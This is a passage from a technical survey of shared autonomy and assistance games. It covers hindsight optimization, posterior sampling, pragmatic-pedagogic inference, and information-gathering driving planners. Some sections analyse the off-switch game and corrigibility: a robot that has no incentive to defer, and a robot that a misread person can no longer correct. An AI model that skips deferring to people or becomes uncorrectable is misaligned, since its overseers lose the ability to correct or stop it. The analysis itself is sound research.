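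$$Q_{HS}(s,b,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_\theta(s,a)$$

The robot takes the action with the highest average. (Javdani and colleagues write the formula in terms of costs to minimize, which changes nothing else.)

The first action has to serve every goal at once, because the robot does not know which is the true one. After that, the formula lets each goal have its own ideal plan. An exact solution would have to choose one policy that works from what the robot will really know, so the two calculations take the maximum in different places:

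$$\max_\pi \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, V^\pi_\theta(s) \;\le\; \sum_\theta b(\theta) \max_\pi V^\pi_\theta(s)$$

The left side is the exact value and the right side is the hindsight value, so the hindsight value is always at least as optimistic. It also takes far less computation, because the robot solves one fully observed problem per goal and never plans over future beliefs.

The shared first action makes the robot hedge. Suppose there are two bites ahead, one to the left and one to the right. Moving forward saves one second whichever bite the user wants. Moving left saves 1.2 seconds if they want the left bite and wastes 0.5 if they want the right one. At even odds, moving forward saves an average of 1 second and moving left saves 0.35. The robot keeps going forward until it is about 88 percent sure the user wants the left bite. If the fork is exactly between two bites, no movement helps with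 both, and the robot helps more only as it grows more confident about which one the user wants.

Some systems average the actions themselves. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a controller that adds up the movements recommended for each goal, weighted by the goal's probability. Averaging actions can fail where averaging values would not. If one goal calls for passing a post on the left and the other on the right, the average movement heads straight for the post. In practice the two methods often agree. Javdani and colleagues' robot cannot search every possible movement, so it follows the slope of the averaged value. Far from the food, this pulls it towards each bite in proportion to that bite's probability.

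The belief comes from a noisily rational human model, in which joystick inputs become exponentially less likely as they become less efficient for a goal. Only the user's inputs count as evidence. If the robot also counted the arm's movement, it would become more confident that the user wanted the left bite as the fork approached it, even though the robot's own pushing partly caused that movement. *TASC* (2025) avoids this feedback by having the robot help only with rotating the hand and infer the goal from how the user moves the hand from place to place.

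To calculate each $Q_\theta$ quickly, Javdani and colleagues assume that the user will stop steering and the robot will finish the task alone. This assumption and a simple cost function based on distance let the robot update its belief and choose a movement 50 times a second.

### Experiments with people

The 2015 study used an easier task. Ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup, each once with hindsight optimization and once with a predict-then-act baseline. They were significantly faster with hindsight and moved the joysticks less. Yet they leaned towards the baseline when asked which they preferred, averaging 2.9 on a scale from 1 (baseline) to 7 (hindsight). The sample was too small for that preference to be significant, but they felt significantly more in control with the baseline. One said of the hindsight arm, "I still don't like feeling it has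 a mind of its own".

The users' joystick inputs may explain why their preferences differed. Some of those who liked the hindsight arm let it make most of the movements itself and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred the baseline often pushed against the hindsight arm, and Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot's strategy differed from the users'. One such user, whose inputs they plot, was still faster with the hindsight arm.

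The 2017 feeding study analyzed data from 22 of its 23 able-bodied participants. Each participant made five attempts with each of four methods: the joystick alone, predict-then-act, hindsight optimization, and a fully autonomous arm that chose a bite itself. The predict-then-act arm helped only 31 percent of the time on average. It took 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold, while users of the hindsight arm finished the whole task in 18.5 seconds on average. Users of the hindsight arm also succeeded significantly more often than with predict-then-act or the joystick alone, and eight of the 22 never needed to switch modes.

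The task favoured hedging because every bite needed the same turn of the fork. The fork started out pointing the wrong way, and turning it to face the plate was the slowest part because it required switching modes. The hindsight arm could make this turn without any information about the user's choice. The baseline waited for evidence of that choice, which could arrive only after the user had done the hardest part manually. Early help offered less benefit in the grasping task because the objects needed little rotation.

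The size of the gap also depends on how the baseline measured confidence. It used the distance from the hand to the nearest target, with zero confidence beyond a set distance. A baseline that used the robot's full belief might have started helping sooner, but the user would still have had to turn the fork.

Users ranked the hindsight arm above the baseline, but not significantly above the joystick alone. Their sense of control fell with each increase in assistance. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) found the same trade-off, with more help from the robot improving performance but reducing people's sense of agency. The feeding arm also had trouble with small errors in how it perceived the plate. When a user tried to correct the fork's final position, the robot kept pulling it back to where it had wrongly located the bite.

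In a third experiment, a person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, and the two could not work on the same box at once. Here hedging meant choosing a box that the person was unlikely to want next. The predict-then-act robot committed to a box once its prediction reached 50 percent confidence, whereas the hindsight robot kept adjusting. The hindsight robot never came within eight centimetres of the person's hand, the distance that counted as a collision, while the predict-then-act robot was that close 0.44 percent of the time. But the hindsight robot moved more slowly, and the average job took 65.9 seconds instead of 60.6. Participants gave lower ratings when there was a collision, but once the analysis accounted for collisions, the method made no significant difference to the ratings.

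Predict-then-act is still used despite these results. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), the user steers directly when the robot is very unsure of the goal, and the robot takes over fully when it is confident. This keeps the user in control when a guess would be risky, but it gives up help that would be useful whichever goal the user has.

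### Hindsight in the drinks problem

The drinks problem shows that the formula leaves out the value of the information gained by asking. With three steps left and even odds, serving a drink scores 0. Waiting has a penalty of 0.1, but the formula assumes that the assistant will then know which drink is wanted and earn 10, so waiting scores 9.9. Asking has a penalty of 1 and scores 9 by the same reasoning, so the assistant waits.

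The assistant learns nothing, because this user reveals nothing unless asked. With two steps left, the scores are the same, so it waits again. On the last step, no later reward is possible, so it guesses, for an expected total reward of −0.2. Under the exact solution, the assistant asks at the start and earns 9.

The formula credits both waiting and asking with the information that only asking provides, so asking looks like waiting with an added penalty. If we removed the option of waiting, the same formula would tell the assistant to ask, and it would earn the full 9. But it would choose to ask only because asking was now the way to pass the time with the smallest penalty.

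If the user instead walks to the right jar during the first wait, hindsight's score of 9.9 for waiting is correct, and the assistant follows the best plan.

Most users fall somewhere between these two. Suppose that on each wait the user walks to the right jar 80 percent of the time, independently of earlier waits. After one wait the likelier drink has a probability of 0.8, so serving it scores 6, but the hindsight value of another wait is still 9.9, so the assistant waits again. A second clue of the same strength cannot improve its guess, since it either confirms the first or cancels it. The assistant ends up with 6 − 0.2 = 5.8, when asking at the start would have earned 9. With time to spare, an assistant using hindsight serves a drink only if it is at least 99.5 percent sure, because it always assumes that one more wait will reveal the goal and lower the score by only 0.1.

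### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game, hindsight gives the exact value of deferring. In the earlier example, the proposed action had a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Deferring is worth 10 if the action is good and 0 if it is bad. Hindsight averages these values, weighted by their probabilities, to get 6, so the robot correctly defers.

The score is exact because the person's reply carries no penalty and leaves the robot with no more decisions to make. The formula overestimates what the robot will know after deferring, but the robot has no use for that knowledge, so the score is unaffected. The score is also exact for a person who makes mistakes. For the noisily rational person in the earlier example, hindsight and the exact calculation both give 3.4.

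The result changes if the person only gives an opinion and the robot then decides for itself. The hindsight approximation would give any such consultation a value of 6, even if the person answered by tossing a coin. The true value in the coin-toss case is 0, because the robot would learn nothing and should switch itself off.

A robot that considers only the likeliest goal has no reason to defer. It assumes that the action is worth +10, expects the person to agree, and scores both acting and deferring at 10. If consulting the person carries any penalty, or if the person might refuse by mistake, the robot acts alone and loses 2 points on average. Hindsight preserves the incentive to defer because it includes the 40 percent chance of a bad outcome in the calculation.

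### Drawing one goal at random

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, is another common shortcut. The assistant draws one goal at random from its belief and follows the best plan for that goal. It may draw again after it has seen more. The method works well for a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts, because trying the machine that seems best in one draw also reveals how good it is.

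In the drinks problem, an assistant that serves the wrong drink cannot try again. Posterior sampling draws tea or coffee with equal probability. If it draws tea, serving tea appears to be worth 10, waiting 9.9 and asking 9, so the assistant serves tea immediately. The drawn goal matches the user's half the time, so the expected total is 0. The assistant never asks, because it plans as if it already knew the answer. For the same reason, it gains nothing when the user is about to reveal the drink.

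| What the user reveals by moving | Exact solution | Hindsight | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | −0.2 | 0 |
| The right drink, 80 percent of the time | 9 | 5.8 | 0 |
| The right drink, always | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0 |

In the off-switch game, a sampled goal produces the same ties as the most likely goal did. If the robot breaks these ties by not consulting the person, it acts 60 percent of the time and switches itself off otherwise, for an average of −1.2.

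*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) compared the two shortcuts on more realistic problems. Its assistant, CLIPS, helps a simulated person who acts for a while and then gives an instruction that may be ambiguous, such as "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. CLIPS works out a joint plan for every possible goal and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person would be to say those words if they had that plan in mind. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the instruction with the person's actions. Like the robot arm, CLIPS does not treat its own actions as evidence of what the person wants.

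The tests used 30 problems in a grid of locked doors, keys and gems, and 25 in a simulated household. In the grid, 97 percent of the help CLIPS chose was correct with hindsight optimization, compared with 91 percent with posterior sampling. Plans were also 9 percent longer with sampling. The gap was much wider in the household, where 87 percent of the help was correct with hindsight optimization and 59 percent with sampling, and plans were 22 percent longer with sampling.

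In one grid problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two. The first leads to both the blue gem and the green gem. The second is on the most efficient route to the blue gem, which is the more likely goal, but opening it would put the green gem out of reach. With hindsight optimization, the robot opens the first door. With posterior sampling, it opens the second door 66 percent of the time, because each sample assumes a single goal and so gives the robot no reason to keep the other gem reachable.

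Sampling did better in one grid problem, where the simulated person had acted inefficiently and CLIPS had inferred the wrong goal. Hindsight carried out the plan for that wrong goal, while sampling sometimes drew the right goal by chance. Randomness gives some protection against a bad model of the human, but it leads to more mistakes when the model is good.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how much a hindsight assistant gains from information it can get without acting. In the main comparison, the assistant stopped updating its belief once the person had given the instruction. Under that condition, a version that inferred goals only from actions chose the right help in the grid 43 percent of the time. When it could keep watching and updating its belief, that rose to 88 percent. The full system had little to gain from further watching because it had already learned most of what it needed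 from the instruction. For cases in which neither words nor actions are enough, they recommend planning over future beliefs, so that the assistant can ask a question.

A robot can also hedge by handing something over. The household robot in *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) samples possible goals and scores each small task by how much time it would save, weighted by the share of sampled goals that include it. If the person has picked up two forks, the robot may infer that they also need two plates without knowing which table they are setting, so it hands them the plates. Before it has seen anything useful, it only watches, because no task is likely enough to be worth doing. Its scoring formula has no term for information, so the robot benefits from whatever the person reveals but has no incentive to seek out more.

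### When free information is enough

Javdani and colleagues knew that their method never gathers information on purpose, but they argue that a robot arm rarely needs to, because the user steers all the time and so reveals the goal whenever it matters. If the same movement suits every bite, the robot does not need to know which one the user wants. If different bites need different movements, the user's inputs will soon show which one they want. An arm that gathered information deliberately might move the fork against the user's wishes, to wherever their next input would reveal most about the goal. Javdani and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that people get frustrated when a system treats them as a source of answers to its questions.

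A theorem by Fern and Tadepalli supports part of this argument. They study an assistant that offers one piece of help before each of the user's actions, such as opening a door or suggesting a folder. It earns 1 if the user accepts. Three conditions apply:

- the user can do the task competently alone;
- the user accepts help whenever it suits their goal;
- unsuitable help does no harm.

Their greedy assistant keeps a list of goals that the user's actions have not ruled out and offers the help that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their prior probabilities. It never plans ahead. Even so, the expected number of rejected offers is at most the entropy of the prior, a standard measure of uncertainty:

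$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rejections}] \le \sum_\theta b_0(\theta) \log_2 \frac{1}{b_0(\theta)}$$

The proof bounds how much probability remains after each rejection. If the assistant opens the left door and the user opens the right one, every goal that the left door suited is ruled out. The assistant chose the left door because the goals it suited had at least as much of the remaining probability as those suited by any other door, so the surviving goals have at most half of it. After $n$ rejections, at most $2^{-n}$ of the original probability remains. The true goal is never ruled out, so $n$ is at most $\log_2 (1/b_0(\theta))$, and averaging this bound over goals gives the entropy.

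With eight equally likely folders, the assistant makes at most three unwanted suggestions, however long the session lasts. If one folder has a probability of 0.9 and the other seven share the rest equally, the expected number is at most 0.75. A wrong prior raises the bound by an amount that depends on how far it is from the true prior. In some problems, no assistant can expect fewer rejections than half the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals, which is 1.5 for eight goals.

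Hindsight optimization behaves almost identically to the greedy rule under these conditions. An assistant that knew the goal would have its help accepted at every step, so the future part of the hindsight score is the same for every offer. Offers therefore differ only in the chance that the user will accept them now. The only difference between the rules is that hindsight optimization uses the full updated belief, while the greedy rule uses the prior over goals not yet ruled out. If each goal allows just one acceptable action in each situation, and only the user's actions provide evidence, the two rules are the same. Fern and Tadepalli prove that the greedy rule is optimal in this case.

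The drinks problem violates the conditions in two ways, because a wrong drink loses 10 points and the user gives no evidence while the assistant waits. The robot arm partly meets them. Its user gives plenty of evidence, but unwanted help can do harm, as the people who fought the arm in the grasping study found.

Recent experiments also complicate the claim that users steer all the time. In the feeding study, many users gave little input until the fork was near all the bites, although by then the robot had finished the part of the task that did not depend on their choice. *Assistron* (2026) had users direct a robot by voice and joystick to rearrange objects to match a picture that only they could see, and they gave input 56.5 percent of the time. Such pauses do no harm if the right action is already clear, but hindsight optimization has no remedy if it isn't. The feeding arm's belief about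 the user's goal stays fixed until the user moves the joystick again, and in the meantime the fork moves to whatever position is best on average across the possible goals.

People may also keep steering when they no longer need to. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a user who wants a tissue while the robot moves in a direction that could lead to either the tissue or a cup. The user cannot tell whether the robot has understood, so they hold on to the joystick. The proposed robot gives up some efficiency to move in a way that makes its guess obvious. The user can then let go, or correct a wrong guess earlier. Hindsight optimization as Javdani and colleagues use it cannot find such a movement, because they model users as ignoring what the robot does.

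Other work relaxes the assumption that the robot has a fixed list of goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) stresses that a robot must determine which goals are plausible in a scene before it can infer the right one.

The evidence that people dislike questions is too weak to support the argument. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), most of the 27 participants, especially novices, wanted a robot in difficulty to ask explicitly for help. Asking for help when stuck differs from asking what someone wants, but both interrupt the person in the same way. The robot in *Casper* (2025) comes closer to asking what someone wants. It uses a model that interprets images and language to guess the user's intention, then waits for the user to confirm before acting. It inferred users' intentions more successfully than the systems it was compared with and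 required less manual effort.

The feeding study could easily have tested whether telling the robot the user's goal saves time. Before each attempt, except with the autonomous arm, the experimenters asked participants to say aloud which bite they wanted, but they used the answer only to judge afterwards whether the attempt had succeeded and did not pass it to the robot. The autonomous arm, which had already settled on a bite, was significantly faster than the hindsight arm, so an arm that knew the user's choice could probably have saved time too. Javdani and colleagues argue that many goals are hard to put into words, such as exactly where to set down an object or how large a bite to cut. That is a good reason to infer goals from the joystick, but participants in this study could have identified their choice among the three bites on the plate with a single word.

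## A block-building robot: settling the goal in one step

Lazarski and Fisac looked for games in which the person can reveal the goal with one action, which makes the assumption behind hindsight optimization true. Their 2026 paper, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, builds on results Lazarski proved in a Princeton senior thesis, *One Step to Alignment* (2026).

The example is a small building game in the style of Tetris. Two blocks are already in place. The person adds one block, then the robot adds another, and each can go at the side or on top. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns the pair 1 point and each wrong one loses 1, so the right shape is worth 2. The robot does not know which shape the person wants, and its only evidence is where the person puts the first block.

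### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fisac build the players' strategies one at a time, each as a response to the one before:

- A person acting alone makes any placement that suits their shape and ignores what the robot might learn from it. If they want A, they put the block at the side. If they want B, both places are equally good, so they choose each half the time.
- A literal robot assumes that the person is acting alone. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule and places its own block accordingly.
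- A teaching person chooses the placement that should get the best response from a literal robot.
- A pragmatic robot assumes that the person is teaching a literal robot, and interprets the placement in that light.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, earlier looked for a full equilibrium, in which the person's choices and the robot's interpretation each account for the other. In a cooking task with four recipes and a simulated person who made occasional mistakes, the equilibrium pair succeeded 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when the person ignored the robot's learning. With a very error-prone person, the rates fell to 29 and 24 percent. Finding the equilibrium took a lot of computation because the planner had to work out choices and interpretations together at every belief. Lazarski and Fisac stop after four levels and ask when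 that is enough.

### The ceiling on literal inference

Suppose the robot starts with probability $b$ that the person wants A, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wants A always does this when acting alone, and someone who wants B does it half the time. The literal robot's new belief in A is therefore

$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

No placement can raise it further. This is the limit for a perfectly rational person, and someone who makes mistakes provides weaker evidence. In general, if an action suits two goals, and the true goal allows $k$ equally good actions while the other allows $m$, the limit is $mb/(mb + k(1-b))$.

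If $b$ is 0.2, the ceiling is one in three. If the person puts their block at the side, the robot still gives B the higher probability, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want B and completes it by putting its own block at the side. Whenever $2b/(1+b)$ is below one half, which means $b$ is below 1/3, a person who wants A gets B whatever they do.

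The ceiling applies to a single action, and in the block game the robot must act after seeing only one. If the person could make several independent choices of this kind first, each side placement would double the odds on A, and a robot that started with a probability of 0.2 for A would favour A after three.

### How teaching gets started

Teaching a literal robot that never makes mistakes would not help. When $b$ is below 1/3, both placements lead it to build B, so a person who wants A has no reason to prefer either. To break the tie, Lazarski and Fisac assume the person teaching expects the literal robot to choose somewhat randomly, with better actions more likely.

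Take $b = 0.2$ again. After a side placement, the literal robot expects 0.67 points from placing its own block at the side and 1.33 from placing it on top. With the noise parameter $\beta^R$ set to 1, it chooses the side 34 percent of the time. After a top placement, the difference in value is larger, and it makes the mistake of choosing the top only 12 percent of the time. The person's expected points are then:

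| Shape wanted | Person places at the side | Person places on top |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A person who wants A prefers the side, and a person who wants B now prefers the top. The literal robot would still usually build the wrong shape for someone who wanted A. But the pragmatic robot can use the same table to conclude that a block at the side means A and a block on top means B. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot immediately becomes certain of the goal from any starting probability strictly between 0 and 1.

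### When one round solves the whole game

Two conditions make this solution exact for the full game, however many steps remain:

1. Each goal has its own best teaching actions, and no action is a best teaching action for two goals.
2. Teaching is free. After any of these actions, the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

Lazarski and Fisac call such games action-separable. In the proof, the first condition means that a rational person's action identifies the goal, so the robot knows it after one step. The second means that this action has not reduced what the pair can achieve. From then on they can follow the best plan for the known goal, so they earn the full-information reward for every possible goal. No other pair of strategies can earn more, because not knowing the goal never helps. Since the two players share one reward, neither can gain by changing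 strategy alone, so their strategies also form an equilibrium.

The block game passes both tests. A block at the side leaves A achievable, and a block on top leaves B achievable, each for the full 2 points.

The algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, computes the literal robot's reply to each human action, scores the actions under each goal, and checks the two conditions. If either condition fails, it reports that the game is not action-separable. The algorithm does not search over future beliefs, and its computation grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player, about the same rate as planning with a known goal.

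### How rational the person has to be

Lazarski and Fisac tested the method by calculation in the block game, with the literal robot as the baseline. They varied the prior, the person's rationality $\beta^H$, and the noise in the literal robot's choices. As the person became more rational, the literal robot's belief levelled off at $2b/(1+b)$, while the pragmatic robot's approached 1.

Their formulas also show that the result depends heavily on the person. With a prior of 0.2 and $\beta^R = 1$, a side placement by someone with $\beta^H = 5$ raises the pragmatic robot's belief in A to 71 percent, while the literal robot's belief can rise to at most 33 percent. With $\beta^H = 1$, the pragmatic robot's belief reaches only 31 percent, and it builds the wrong shape too. Its belief passes 50 percent when $\beta^H$ is about 2.7.

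A robot with a strong wrong prior is much harder to correct. At a prior of 0.01, one of the cases Lazarski and Fisac plot, $\beta^H$ has to be about 267. The literal robot is so sure of B that a person who wants B gains only 0.017 points by putting their block on top, and the signal works only if people reliably act on that difference. Adjusting the assumed noise does not remove the problem, because the rationality required rises exponentially as the literal robot becomes more precise and without limit as its choices become random. The guarantee that the robot can be corrected from any prior assumes a perfectly rational person.

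### A robot that never probes

In an action-separable game, the robot has no reason to sacrifice reward for information. The person supplies all of it without reducing the pair's reward, which is already as high as possible. The method preserves the behaviour of an exact solution in these games, but only because the conditions exclude every problem in which the robot would benefit from asking a question.

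These conditions exclude many problems. Each goal needs at least one action of its own, so there can be no more goals than human actions. This rules out a problem with six recipes and four cooking actions. The office-supplies game fails the second condition because the person gave up 0.04 points to send their signal. In the drinks problem, the user does nothing informative unless asked, so the assistant has nothing to interpret.

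This approach fails in games where nothing gives the signals a starting meaning. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who presses a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object. Matching the colors is the obvious code, but the reverse would work equally well if both players expected it. If the buttons do nothing else, a person acting alone is indifferent between them whichever object they want. The literal robot then learns nothing from either button, so the later levels have no difference between the buttons to build on. In the block game, the task itself gives the moves a starting meaning, because a block on top already spoils shape A.

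Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that without these conditions, even a game of single exchanges can be intractable. Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work the case where one action suits several goals, so it rules out some goals but leaves more than one possible.

A robot that probes for the person's goal could help in some of these games. The planner in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* steers the person towards situations where different goals call for different next actions, so even a literal reading of the person's action is informative. The pragmatic robot has no comparable way to improve the evidence it receives.

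The pragmatic robot stays correctable in the narrow sense that a rational person can bring it to the right goal with one action. AI safety researchers usually mean more by "corrigible", including that a machine accepts being corrected later or switched off. But once the robot gives shape B a probability of 0, Bayes' rule can never raise that probability, so in a longer task a person it had misread could not correct the robot. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an Alignment Forum post, notes a related weakness in the off-switch game, where the guarantee of corrigibility can fail if a wrong model gives the robot the wrong probabilities.

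### If the person is not teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that in any game where both players share a reward, reading a teacher literally is at least as good as reading lessons into the actions of someone who is acting alone. The proof makes three comparisons. With a teacher, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best response to teaching. With a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as a person acting alone, because teaching is meant to improve on acting alone. With a person acting alone, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because it is the best response to that person. The last two comparisons together show that a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a person acting alone.

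The block game follows this ranking. Suppose 20 percent of people want A and the robot knows it. The pairs then build the right shape this often, if the person and the robot make no random errors:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching person | 80% | 100% |
| Person acting alone | 80% | 60% |

The literal robot always builds B. The pragmatic robot builds A for everyone who wants it, but also for half the people who want B and are not teaching, because they happen to put their block at the side. The pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than half of people teach. If the prior on A is 0.1, the break-even share rises to 78 percent.

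Data from people make the objection stronger. Milli and Dragan reused an experiment from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), in which 60 participants crossed a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. Some only had to do the task. Others acted as teachers, knowing that a learner would watch them and then cross another grid, with the learner's points added to the teacher's own bonus. The teachers behaved differently, detouring through safe colours and looping between them. Yet even from the teachers' routes, a literal robot identified which tiles were safe slightly more often than a pragmatic one, though the difference was not significant.

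One reason is that the teaching model fitted only 70 percent of the teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture of teachers, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent but stayed above the literal robot's. Real teachers must therefore also have departed from the model in ways the mixture did not capture.

An obvious fix is for the robot to allow for both kinds of person. In the block game, a robot that assumed 30 percent of people act alone would raise its belief in A from 20 to 62.5 percent after a side placement. It would still build A, and in a longer task it could still change its mind. But when Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a mixed model that predicted the teachers' actions far better, its inferences did not improve. A model can predict most actions well and still misjudge which goal an ambiguous action favours, and the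 robot needs to get that comparison right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that small, carefully chosen errors in a human model can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. It also gives assumptions under which the reward error grows only in proportion to the model error.

Lazarski and Fisac's conditions partly answer the objection, because in their games a person loses nothing by teaching the robot, so someone who understands the code has no reason to ignore it. But a person who wants B and isn't thinking about the robot also loses nothing by putting a block at the side, so the task itself gives them no reason to send the right signal.

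Experiments suggest that people teach to some extent without being told to, but that one action seldom identifies the goal. In *Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 80 pairs of people moved coloured blocks between rooms, and only one member of each pair knew which of 48 goals they were working towards. That person's useful first moves ruled out more goals than randomly chosen useful moves would have. Even so, a revealing move could leave several goals possible, and one move analysed in the paper fits six. The partners who didn't know the goal passed on more than 40 percent of their first turns, apparently to see more before acting.

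Milli and Dragan suggest helping people become better teachers instead of building robots that assume people already teach well. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) supports this for a different kind of teaching, in which people demonstrate a task by controlling the robot. In a study with 20 novices, robots that learned a block-manipulation task from trained participants succeeded 63 percentage points more often than robots that learned from untrained participants. Two months later, the trained participants still taught better on new tasks. The training improved demonstrations of how to do a task, but nobody has shown that similar training would teach people to signal which task they want.

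## A car that tests other drivers: adding a reward for information

A robot that only observes people learns little unless they do something revealing, and drivers often don't. On a motorway, an attentive driver and one looking at a phone may hold the same speed until another car moves towards them. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) designed a simulated self-driving car that moves towards another car to find out whether its driver is paying attention. Its planner adds a reward for reducing uncertainty to the ordinary reward for driving well.

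The car faces the same kind of problem as in an assistance POMDP, with the other driver's attentiveness as the hidden variable $\theta$. It is not an assistance game, however, because the other driver is not the car's user and does not share its reward. Sadigh and colleagues present their method as an alternative to approximations such as hindsight optimization, which they say give up the ability to gather information actively.

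### The objective

The car measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its belief, $\mathcal{H}(b)$. With two types of driver, this is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the car is certain. The reward for each step is

$$r = \mathcal{H}(b_t) - \mathcal{H}(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

where $r_{\text{goal}}$ covers ordinary driving, including avoiding collisions. Sadigh and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$ by experiment.

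Suppose the car starts with even odds that the other driver is attentive or distracted, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. An attentive driver would slow down for a nudge 90 percent of the time, and a distracted one 10 percent of the time. After either reaction, the car would be 90 percent sure which type the driver is. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the information reward for the nudge is 0.53 bits. If the car stays in its lane and both types would drive on in the same way, the reward is zero.

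The planner chooses continuous steering and acceleration inputs, so it cannot list the options in a search tree. At each moment it does the following:

1. Propose a sequence of inputs for the next few steps.
2. For each type of driver, predict the reaction that would maximize that driver's own reward, assuming they know what the car will do.
3. Work out what belief each reaction would produce, and average the car's total reward over the types.
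4. Adjust the inputs to raise that average, and repeat until it stops improving.
5. Carry out the start of the plan, observe the real reaction, update the belief and plan again.

The fourth step requires knowing how the driver's reaction $u_H^*$ would change if the car's inputs $u_R$ changed slightly. Because the predicted reaction maximizes the driver's reward $R_H$, the slope of $R_H$ is zero at that point. Differentiating this condition gives

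$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\, \partial u_R}$$

so a standard gradient method can improve the whole plan in close to real time.

The planner needs the extra reward because each plan is a fixed sequence of inputs, which cannot include an instruction such as "finish the merge if the driver slows down, otherwise go back". A plan that cannot respond to new information gains nothing from acquiring it, so without the extra reward the planner would treat a nudge as a risk with no benefit. The car uses what it learns only when it plans again.

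### Tests with attentive and distracted drivers

Sadigh and colleagues learned a model of an attentive driver from demonstrations in a simulator, then made a distracted version that cared less about avoiding collisions. The planner found a different test for each of three situations. The car moved partway into the next lane on a highway, braked when the other driver was behind it, and inched forward at an intersection. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres. A passive car, which updated its belief in the same way but had no information reward, stayed in its lane or waited. In simulation, the active car had the more accurate belief in every situation, and the passive car sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones.

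Eight people then drove in the simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The active car identified their state significantly better than the passive one in both conditions. The reward term for ordinary driving also made the active car back off when the driver was distracted, by returning to its own lane, braking less sharply, or reversing to make room at the intersection.

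The study measured the car's beliefs, and Sadigh and colleagues do not claim that the method solves the full POMDP better. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the study, reports that active estimation also improved efficiency. Neither the experiment nor the simulations tested whether drivers would accept being probed. Sadigh and colleagues point out that a defensive driver might respond to probing by becoming more aggressive, which would change what the test was meant to measure.

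Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, used the same method to find out whether a driver wanted to merge into the car's lane. The car slowed down and shifted sideways to make room, and a driver who wanted to merge started to do so, finishing sooner than with a passive car. The car's reward gave it no incentive to help, but the most informative action happened to be helpful. In other runs, the ordinary driving reward was too weak to keep the car safe, and the car came dangerously close to the other vehicle, collided with it or left the road.

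### Later driving planners

In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) found that a lane-changing planner that knew every driver's hidden characteristics performed significantly better than one that assumed all drivers were the same. Probing other drivers could improve on the simpler planner by at most this difference.

Passive observation can also make a car more confident in a wrong answer. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) simulated a driver who wanted to go faster but was not showing it. The passive car grew more confident that the driver wanted to travel at only 19.86 metres per second. The active car tested the driver's desired speed, then manoeuvred to help them into the faster lane, which raised their speed by 20 percent.

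The bonus can also be added to tree search, as Dai, Bae and Isele (2023) did for a car merging into dense traffic in *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*. A deep enough search would account for the value of information without a bonus, but theirs looked only four steps ahead. They designed the simulated drivers to behave differently from the planner's human model. With one other driver and half a second to search, the planner's beliefs were accurate 87.5 percent of the time with the bonus and 81 percent without it. With two other drivers the gain was smaller, from 79.8 to 82.5 percent.

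Two planners from 2026 try to control the risk of probing. Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, limit the average penalty for a manoeuvre across its worst simulated outcomes. In simulated merges and intersections, their planner succeeded more often and finished sooner than existing methods. But their entropy formula adds up the uncertainty about how each type of driver would behave without weighting it by how likely that type is. The planner therefore gives full credit for learning how a driver would yield, even when that driver almost certainly won't.

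Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, make the incentive fade as the car learns. If $P$ is the variance of the car's belief about the driver, the planner pays a penalty proportional to $\rho = P/(1+P)$. They prove that seeking information can raise the cost of a plan by at most

$$\lambda_{\text{info}}\, \rho + \epsilon$$

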